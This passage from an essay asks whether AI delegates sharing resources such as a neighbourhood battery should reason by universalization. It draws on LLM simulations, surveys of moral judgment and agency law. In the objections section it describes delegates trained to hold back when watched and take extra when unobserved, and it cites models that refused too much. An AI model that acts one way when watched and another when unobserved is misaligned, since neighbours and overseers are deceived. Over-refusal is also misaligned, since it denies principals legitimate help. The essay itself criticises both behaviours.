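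The 2026 result is still relevant to the hint, because if a model can already calculate the sustainable share but doesn't keep to it, supplying the number should make little difference. Giving GPT-4o-mini GovSim's hint while it plays the king would be a simple way to test whether the hint does more than supply that number.

Asking "What if everybody did that?" may not restrain a king, though, because the king can correctly reply that nobody else is able to take everything that remains. The stronger objection is that the king's act ruins the pool on its own, which anyone judging by outcomes can recognize.

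### Agents for many different users

In the studies described so far, the experimenters set each agent's goal. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the situation of delegates, whose principals choose their instructions. It cites a real case in which AI crawlers collecting training data overwhelmed some small code-hosting websites.

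Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for shared-resource games and turn them into code. They requested a selfish strategy in half of the instructions and one that served the group in the other half. The code could play without further calls to the model, so they could test groups of up to 256.

In one of the games, a resource recovers fully if everyone harvests with restraint. A single intensive user lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of 4, but by only 0.8% in a group of 64. In the larger group, the damage one user does is hard to notice, and almost all of it falls on other people.

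Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of more successful users. With groups of 4, the population ended up with 91% of the possible welfare, and 56% of users chose strategies that served the group. With groups of 64, those figures fell to 15% and 19%. The figures depend on how strongly users favour success when copying, but larger groups did worse in all three games.

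Asking for a public-spirited strategy did not always help. When 64 Gemini strategies were all instructed to serve the group, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare. Based on the code, Willis and colleagues suggest that the models' strategies for this game respond mainly to the remaining stock and less to what others do. Such a strategy may not call for restraint until the stock has fallen, whereas universalization could call for it while the resource is still full.

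One alternative is to have a single agent act for everyone, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' calculations suggest could help. In these calculations, a single planner serving all four households preserves the reserve even when each round counts for only 90% as much as the one before, while self-interested agents that discount future rounds at the same rate drain it.

### When breaches spread

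The people who judged John had to accept that nobody would follow his example, and many seem to have found this hard to believe. The same assumption may be no safer for AI delegates, because the users they act for can copy one another. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, selfish instructions spread through the large groups by copying until most users had adopted them.

The researchers built this copying into the simulation, so the results don't show how often real users would imitate one another. But wherever others are likely to copy a breach, the likely consequences are a reason to object to it, even without universalizing.

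Agents can also act alike without seeing one another. In one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, two copies of a model had to collect eight balls from a table, but neither got a ball if both reached for the same one. With identical instructions and no randomness in their choices, the copies never finished the task because they kept reaching for the same ball. Similarly, if one of ten thousand copies of a delegate concludes that it can safely check the clinic's booking page every second because nobody else will, most of the others will probably reach the same conclusion independently, and the page will go down.

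Makrehchi (2025), in *When Small Acts Scale*, offers a simple model of how far an act spreads through influence. Suppose b people see the act, a fraction α of its influence survives each further step through the network, and each person has a probability q of adopting the behaviour and passing it on. The spread ratio is r = bαq. Over d steps, the total effect is the direct effect multiplied by

M = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(d−1)

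If r is below 1, M never exceeds 1/(1 − r). In one of Makrehchi's examples, r is 0.6, so the total effect of a public endorsement of vaccination is at most 2.5 times its direct effect. If r is above 1, the total effect keeps growing. With r at 2.1, it is 77 times the direct effect after six steps. All these values are invented for illustration.

There is some evidence that behaviour spreads like this among people. Makrehchi cites experiments by Fowler and Christakis on contributing to a common fund, where both cooperative and uncooperative choices influenced people up to three steps away. But the formula can count people twice when a network contains loops, and it attributes to the first person everything that others later choose to do.

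Makrehchi distinguishes this kind of spread from Kant's test, which doesn't predict that anyone else will act on the principle. Universalization differs from spread in the same way. If a delegate overuses the booking page where no other agent can see it, r is zero, but universalization still counts against the act if thousands of others would like to do the same. Conversely, hardly anyone might think of overusing the page until one delegate does so publicly and others copy it. Counting only those who were interested beforehand would make that delegate's act look harmless, even though it helped cause the overload.

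## Whether delegates should copy the human pattern

Researchers have measured how long a shared resource lasts when AI agents manage it, but not whether the people who depend on it would accept the agents' choices. The argument that delegates should universalize as people do relies on that acceptance. It has four premises:

1. People judge the use of shared resources by universalizing.
2. They judge delegates as they judge people.
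3. They will see a delegate as legitimate if its choices match their judgments.
4. That is reason enough to cost the delegate's principal something.

If all four are true, a delegate should hold back when many others want to do the same thing and it would be disastrous if they all did, even if its own act would harm nobody.

The first three premises are about what people think, and people can accept a practice that is wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call it a fallacy to infer what is right from what people do or believe. One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians behaved well, but on a crowded New York street the wheelchair might have learned to jostle. Only the fourth premise is about what a delegate ought to do, so it needs support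 that surveys of moral judgment can't supply.

### One tool among several

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which Levine and her co-authors revised in March 2026, makes the most developed case for building universalization into AI systems. They propose that a system approximate agreement as people do, through rules, universalization, simulated negotiation and, when necessary, actual negotiation. They describe universalization as a highly simplified form of bargaining because it assumes that everyone would follow the same policy and that the bargainers would judge it by a standard chosen in advance.

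The system should choose the method m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C(m)]

Here Δu_i is what person i gains from the resulting arrangement compared with no cooperation. As in the Nash bargaining solution, the product of these gains measures mutual benefit. C(m) is the cost of deciding, including computing time and the trouble of asking people what they want. The formula uses the expected value, E, because the system is unsure how much each person would gain.

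Suppose the value of a decision method is the product of two people's gains minus the effort the method takes. Applying a rule gives them 3 each and takes no effort, for a value of 9. Universalizing gives them 4 and 3 and takes 1 unit of effort, for a value of 11. Simulating a negotiation gives them 4 each and takes 6 units, for a value of 10. The system should universalize. If the stakes are higher and all the gains double while the effort stays the same, the values become 36, 47 and 58, so the system should simulate the negotiation.

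The formula's result depends on the unit used to measure welfare. If we halve the unit, every gain and cost doubles as a number, although nothing else has changed. The product then becomes four times as large for two people and about a million times as large for twenty, while the cost only doubles. Designers would have to settle on a scale before they could use the formula to decide how hard a delegate should think. Levine and her co-authors offer the formula as one possible formalization and leave the details to future work.

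To test part of the proposal, they asked four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) to judge 240 short cases, such as whether an agent should open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. The correct answer was to follow the rule in the 120 easy cases, where breaking it would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone, and to break it in the 120 hard cases, where doing so would benefit everyone involved.

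When prompted to apply simple rules, the models used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly everything right but used the most computation. They came in between when prompted to choose between these methods according to the stakes and how unusual the case was. Models that only answered yes or no were reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

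The researchers decided the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for the same thing. The high scores therefore show that models can follow this instruction, but not that the people affected would accept the answers.

The experiment did not test universalization. The prompt for choosing a method offered only rules and simulated bargaining, and the bargaining instructions told models to assume that their answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent, because the parties could negotiate again next time. Universalizing is roughly the opposite, because it treats one person's permission as everyone's. The rule prompt permitted any act that no rule covered, so it would have let John use his hook. For evidence on universalization, the paper cites the fishing simulations by Piatti and colleagues, where the prompt also gave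 agents a safe limit.

In their 2026 commentary on the theory, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying it to centre on impartial deliberation. They think this version could identify principles for AI systems and guide the systems' moral reasoning efficiently. The change matters because a bargain reflects each side's power, as it would on the lake with the tour boat. A household with its own generator could demand a larger share of a neighbourhood battery because it would suffer least if the talks failed, but an impartial deliberator would ignore that advantage.

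### Do people judge delegates as they judge people?

The first premise is false as a claim about everyone, since even the highest estimate has only nearly two-thirds of adults universalizing. But others' interest and the risk of harm do shift the balance of opinion, so a delegate's designers have a pattern to copy. They still need to know whether people apply it to machines.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes the closest evidence about a shared resource, an experiment by Stuart and Kneer. People judged a human, a corporation or a robot that decided to use a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. They blamed the robot somewhat, but less than they blamed the human or the corporation. But a single actor's decision caused the pollution, so people could object to it without imagining anyone else doing the same.

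Other findings differ on whether people hold machines to a stricter standard. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, people might excuse a delegate's harmless breach more readily than John's. But *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports, from eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total, that people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. So they don't simply want robots to save as many people as possible.

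*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites a finding by Kneer and Viehoff that bears more directly on sharing. When a resource is scarce, people are more likely to say that an AI should put fairness before total welfare than that a human should. If people object to overuse because it is unfair, they could be stricter with a delegate than with John.

Chen and Xie's experiment matters here because a delegate always has people behind it. They asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each group judged a different person or machine.

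| Who is judged | Diverting the train is permissible | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that company engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

On average, people judged the repairman and the robot alike. With about 250 people in each group, the true difference in permissibility could be as large as 8 points either way. Mentioning the engineers reduced the share who found the robot's act permissible by 9 points (p = 0.029), so people may judge a delegate differently once they think about who built it or whom it serves. But the engineers weren't the robot's principals, and deciding whom to sacrifice is very different from taking a little too much electricity.

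People may also put some of the blame for a delegate's acts on its principal. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people held decision-makers who followed AI advice more responsible than those who followed human advice, but punished both equally. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found, in an experiment with 50 people, that participants blamed the AI more than its user and thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome.

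Some of this variation comes from what researchers compare. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two studies. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than its human co-driver when both made mistakes. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The paper also separates blame from paying for the damage. In one survey it cites, people held both the developers and the users of a machine responsible for harm it caused, but expected developers to pay more. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* also describes the evidence on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

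None of these studies tests universalization by a delegate. Their participants judged acts that caused harm, or choices about whom to save, whereas John's act harmed nobody. The second premise is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one, since people often judge machines much as they judge humans. They could still universalize when judging John but consider only outcomes when judging his delegate for the same act.

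### Would matching judgments earn acceptance?

Even if people judged delegates exactly as they judge one another, they might not accept a delegate's decision when they would have made the same one. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on redistributing money, more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideals of fairness.

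People also care how others reach a decision. Mullen and Bauman list features of a fair procedure identified by research on justice, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias, a way to correct mistakes and a chance for those affected to speak. A delegate that universalizes privately could be consistent and unbiased, but it would give nobody a say. Mullen and Bauman add that people may trust a decision-maker until an immoral outcome makes them reconsider, so a delegate could match its neighbours' judgments for months and still lose their trust after one blackout.

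Another difficulty is that, to the neighbours, the delegate belongs to someone else. In *Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users*, people worked on a task like an escape room with help from an artificial assistant. The results suggest that people can see someone else's agent as loyal to its owner. If neighbours see a delegate this way, they may doubt its claim that few others want more electricity, since its owner benefits if they believe it.

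People may also fail to return a delegate's restraint. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people behave less generously and less morally towards artificial agents than towards other people. The difference might be smaller when people know that the delegate acts for a person, because taking advantage of it then means taking advantage of that person.

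The evidence on what people want from their own agents is mixed. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. In a game where a group had to reach a shared target or risk losing money, groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed agents to play for them. But the review also cites studies in which delegation led to more selfishness and even cheating. None of this research measures both how people want their own delegate to treat a shared resource and how they want their neighbours' delegates to treat it. People could well want everyone else's delegates to show restraint while exempting their own.

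### What the principal can fairly lose

When a delegate holds back, its principal loses the value of the extra use. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes from agency law, which governs people who act for others, that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to their principals except where this would break the law. Taking a large share of an unregulated resource is usually legal, so by this standard a delegate that held back against its principal's wishes would be disloyal.

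*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) also argues that an agent must stay loyal to the principal it represents, even when other people pressure it. In its tests, methods that made models better at protecting the principal's information also made them refuse too much. A delegate told to consider everyone's interests might likewise start refusing ordinary requests.

Levine and her co-authors limit loyalty differently. They think an agent should be "reasonably steerable", meaning that its principal can direct it, but not to cause others severe or permanent harm or to stop other people's agents from achieving their goals. A single breach like John's does neither, so to rule it out they have to appeal to what the affected people would find mutually acceptable. Universalization is one way to estimate that.

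A principal can also benefit from being seen as legitimate. Suppose a breach would gain the principal 2, but if the other users noticed, they would exclude the principal, who would lose 50. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of being noticed is above 4%. This gives many principals a good reason to accept some loss, but the reason disappears when nobody can see what the delegate does, so a delegate that cared only about perceived legitimacy would take more when unobserved.

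A reason to hold back when nobody would find out has to concern what the principal owes other users. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* describes universalization as a way of asking whether someone is taking a privilege they couldn't grant to everyone. If John's catch is safe only because nineteen people have given up theirs, he owes them something whether or not they find out. This is a plausible moral argument for the fourth premise that doesn't rely on legitimacy. An action can also be justified without being accepted. A delegate might be right to draw extra power for a ventilator, even if neighbours who don't know about it resent the extra use.

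### Twenty delegates and one battery

Suppose twenty households share a battery that holds 113 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for the night, and each has an AI delegate to manage its use. The quota is 5 kWh per household, but some principals would like 7. If six households take 7 kWh and fourteen take 5, they use 112 kWh and the battery lasts until morning. If a seventh takes 7 kWh, the total is 114 and everybody loses power before morning. Two principals want the extra energy on a mild night, and fifteen want it on a cold night.

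An outcome-based delegate takes an extra 2 kWh if it predicts that doing so will cause no harm. If it expects the others to keep to their quotas, it takes the energy on both nights. On the mild night, two delegates do this without causing trouble. On the cold night, fifteen make the same mistaken prediction, battery use rises to 130 kWh and the power goes out. They could avoid the outage by drawing energy in turn and watching the total. Six would then take extra and the rest would not.

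A more careful outcome-based delegate would estimate the risk. If each of the other fourteen interested households has a 20% chance of taking extra, there is about a 3% chance that exactly six will, in which case one more would cause the blackout. Suppose the harm of a blackout to the building is 60 times the benefit of the extra energy to one household. The expected loss from taking extra is then about 1.9 for a gain of 1, and the delegate should hold back. If the chance for each household is only 10%, the expected loss is below 0.1 and the delegate should go ahead, so its restraint depends entirely on its forecast of what the other households will do.

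A fixed-rule delegate keeps to 5 kWh on both nights. A universalizing delegate imagines every principal who wants more than the quota feeling free to take it. It takes more on the mild night, when two principals would do so, and keeps to the quota on the cold night, when fifteen would.

| Type of delegate | Mild night: 2 want more | Cold night: 15 want more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based, expecting others to keep to the quota | 2 take extra; the battery lasts | 15 take extra; the battery fails |
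| Outcome-based, drawing in turn | 2 take extra; the battery lasts | 6 take extra; the battery lasts |
| Fixed-rule | Nobody takes extra; the battery lasts | Nobody takes extra; the battery lasts |
| Universalizing | 2 take extra; the battery lasts | Nobody takes extra; the battery lasts |

The universalizing delegates protect the battery on the cold night and allow harmless use on the mild one. But they leave 13 kWh unused on the cold night, enough to give six households the extra energy. If the fifteen households took turns, each could have it on two cold nights out of five.

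Their restraint is also useful only if at least nine of the fifteen delegates hold back on the cold night. If eight universalize and seven take extra, the principals of those eight give up energy and lose power anyway. The human formula doesn't include how many people are actually acting, so a delegate that copied it exactly would keep holding back even when it knew this was useless, and its principal could reasonably object.

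On the cold night, the universalizing delegates do the same as the fixed-rule ones, so neighbours who see only how much each household uses have no reason to prefer either. But on the mild night, two universalizing delegates exceed their quotas. Some people would probably disapprove, since 24% objected to John even when nobody else wanted the hook. If perceived legitimacy were all that mattered, the fixed rule might be the safer choice. But universalization benefits the principal, who gets extra energy when it harms nobody and every other household could have the same permission.

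### Objections and replies

Many people do not universalize, so a delegate that does will sometimes disagree with them. People who think the extra use is acceptable will rarely mind if someone else's delegate holds back, but they may mind if their own does. People who want the quota kept whatever happens will mind when a universalizing delegate exceeds it.

Because people's judgments are mixed, designers also need to specify what a delegate should copy. In the first fishing experiment, 44% of people accepted John's act when everyone wanted the hook. Suppose each delegate on the cold night took extra with a probability of 44%, so that together they reproduced the human split. About 52% of the time, seven or more of the fifteen would take extra and the battery would fail. Designers should copy the reasoning of the people who universalize, and apply it consistently. They would then be siding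 with some people against others, so they would have to defend that choice and couldn't say they were simply reflecting what people think.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) make a related criticism of three current methods: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. Training a delegate on the average verdict about John would have the same weakness.

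The pattern also permits breaches when few people are interested. This seems right on the mild night, since the quota exists to keep the battery working and two extra draws don't threaten it. But neighbours who see two households running extra heaters may start to want the same, and a delegate using last week's count would miss them. The delegate would need to recount the interested households each night and leave some margin below seven.

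Counting is difficult because nobody can observe interest directly. Suppose each of the twenty households independently has a 30% chance of wanting more. On average, six will want more, which the battery can support, but there is a 39% chance that at least seven will. If each household's chance is 15%, the risk falls to about 2%. A delegate that used only the average would take a large risk in the first case without noticing. A delegate that is unsure should keep to the quota.

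Principals may also misreport their interest. Someone who wants extra energy has a reason to say that few others do, while someone who wants the quota kept can pretend to be interested. If six principals want more, a single false claim brings the count to seven and stops them all. Meter readings can't verify these reports, because a household that wants more but holds back looks the same as one that doesn't want more. Asking principals to pay a little for extra energy would discourage false claims, but also poorer households with a real need.

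Copies of one model may all act alike. This helps when they reason well, since they will all hold back on the cold night, but it is dangerous when they make a mistake. Suppose each of the fifteen delegates has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that few principals want more. If their errors are independent, seven or more will make this mistake only about 0.03% of the time. If they all make it together, the battery fails 10% of the time. Using several models or a separate count of interest would reduce this risk. An outcome-based delegate that knows the others are copies should also take into account that they will probably choose as it does. It would then often reach the same decision as a universalizing delegate, without imagining a world different from the real one.

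Finally, restraint that is only for show may mislead people. A company could train delegates to talk about what would happen if everyone took more and to hold back when watched, but to take extra when nobody checks. Neighbours would then accept a practice that doesn't exist. Hidden restraint can deceive the principal too. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that secret instructions from the company deploying an agent may conflict with the user's and so violate the duty of loyalty. Its example is a shopping agent that favours certain sellers, but a secret instruction to save electricity could raise the same problem. The company should tell both principals and neighbours how the delegates decide, and let someone independent check that account against how much the delegates actually use.

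### Published rules, consent and negotiation

The building could avoid much of this by publishing a rule. For example, households could request extra energy by eight in the evening. If no more than six ask, they would receive it; otherwise, everyone would keep to the quota. This gives the same result as universalization on both nights, but neighbours can check it, and no delegate has to guess how many people are interested. The rule doesn't prevent false requests. Levine and her co-authors suggest drawing rules for AI systems directly from democratic processes, which would give people a reason to accept a rule even when they disagree with a particular result.

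A published rule can still be too rigid. Levine and her co-authors describe a town with a 10 p.m. noise limit where everyone near a New Year's Eve party has agreed to late music. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the rule's purpose could justify an exception. Similarly, a delegate might let one household exceed its quota if all the others had agreed, but it would need evidence that they had agreed, not just a prediction that they would.

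A delegate's restraint is no longer disloyal if its principal has consented to it, knowing in advance that the delegate will sometimes hold back and what the principal is likely to lose as a result. But one principal's consent doesn't make the arrangement fair to the neighbours or show that they accept it. On the cold night, each of the fifteen might refuse to hold back unless the others did. They would probably find it easier to agree in the autumn, before anyone knows who will need the extra energy.

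Actual negotiation could do better than either the quota or universalization, because the households could agree to take turns and use most of the spare 13 kWh. Negotiation also gives people the say they expect from a fair procedure. Delegates can exchange offers in seconds, so the cost of deciding, C(m), may be low enough for them to negotiate where people would universalize.

Finding out what principals want still takes time, and some principals won't hand over the decision. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied bargaining among several people who could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate with full authority. Participants did not favour the delegate, even though it required the least effort, perhaps because they valued control or didn't know how well it performed. One person's refusal to delegate could also leave others with worse offers. A negotiated deal can still favour the household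 with the generator, so the building would need to limit what its delegates could demand.

Universalization is most useful when the households don't yet have a rule. If the first cold night comes before they have time to negotiate one, a delegate that knows many principals want more should provisionally keep to an equal share. It should tell its principal that it is doing so and what it is giving up, so that the households can replace its judgment with a rule of their own.
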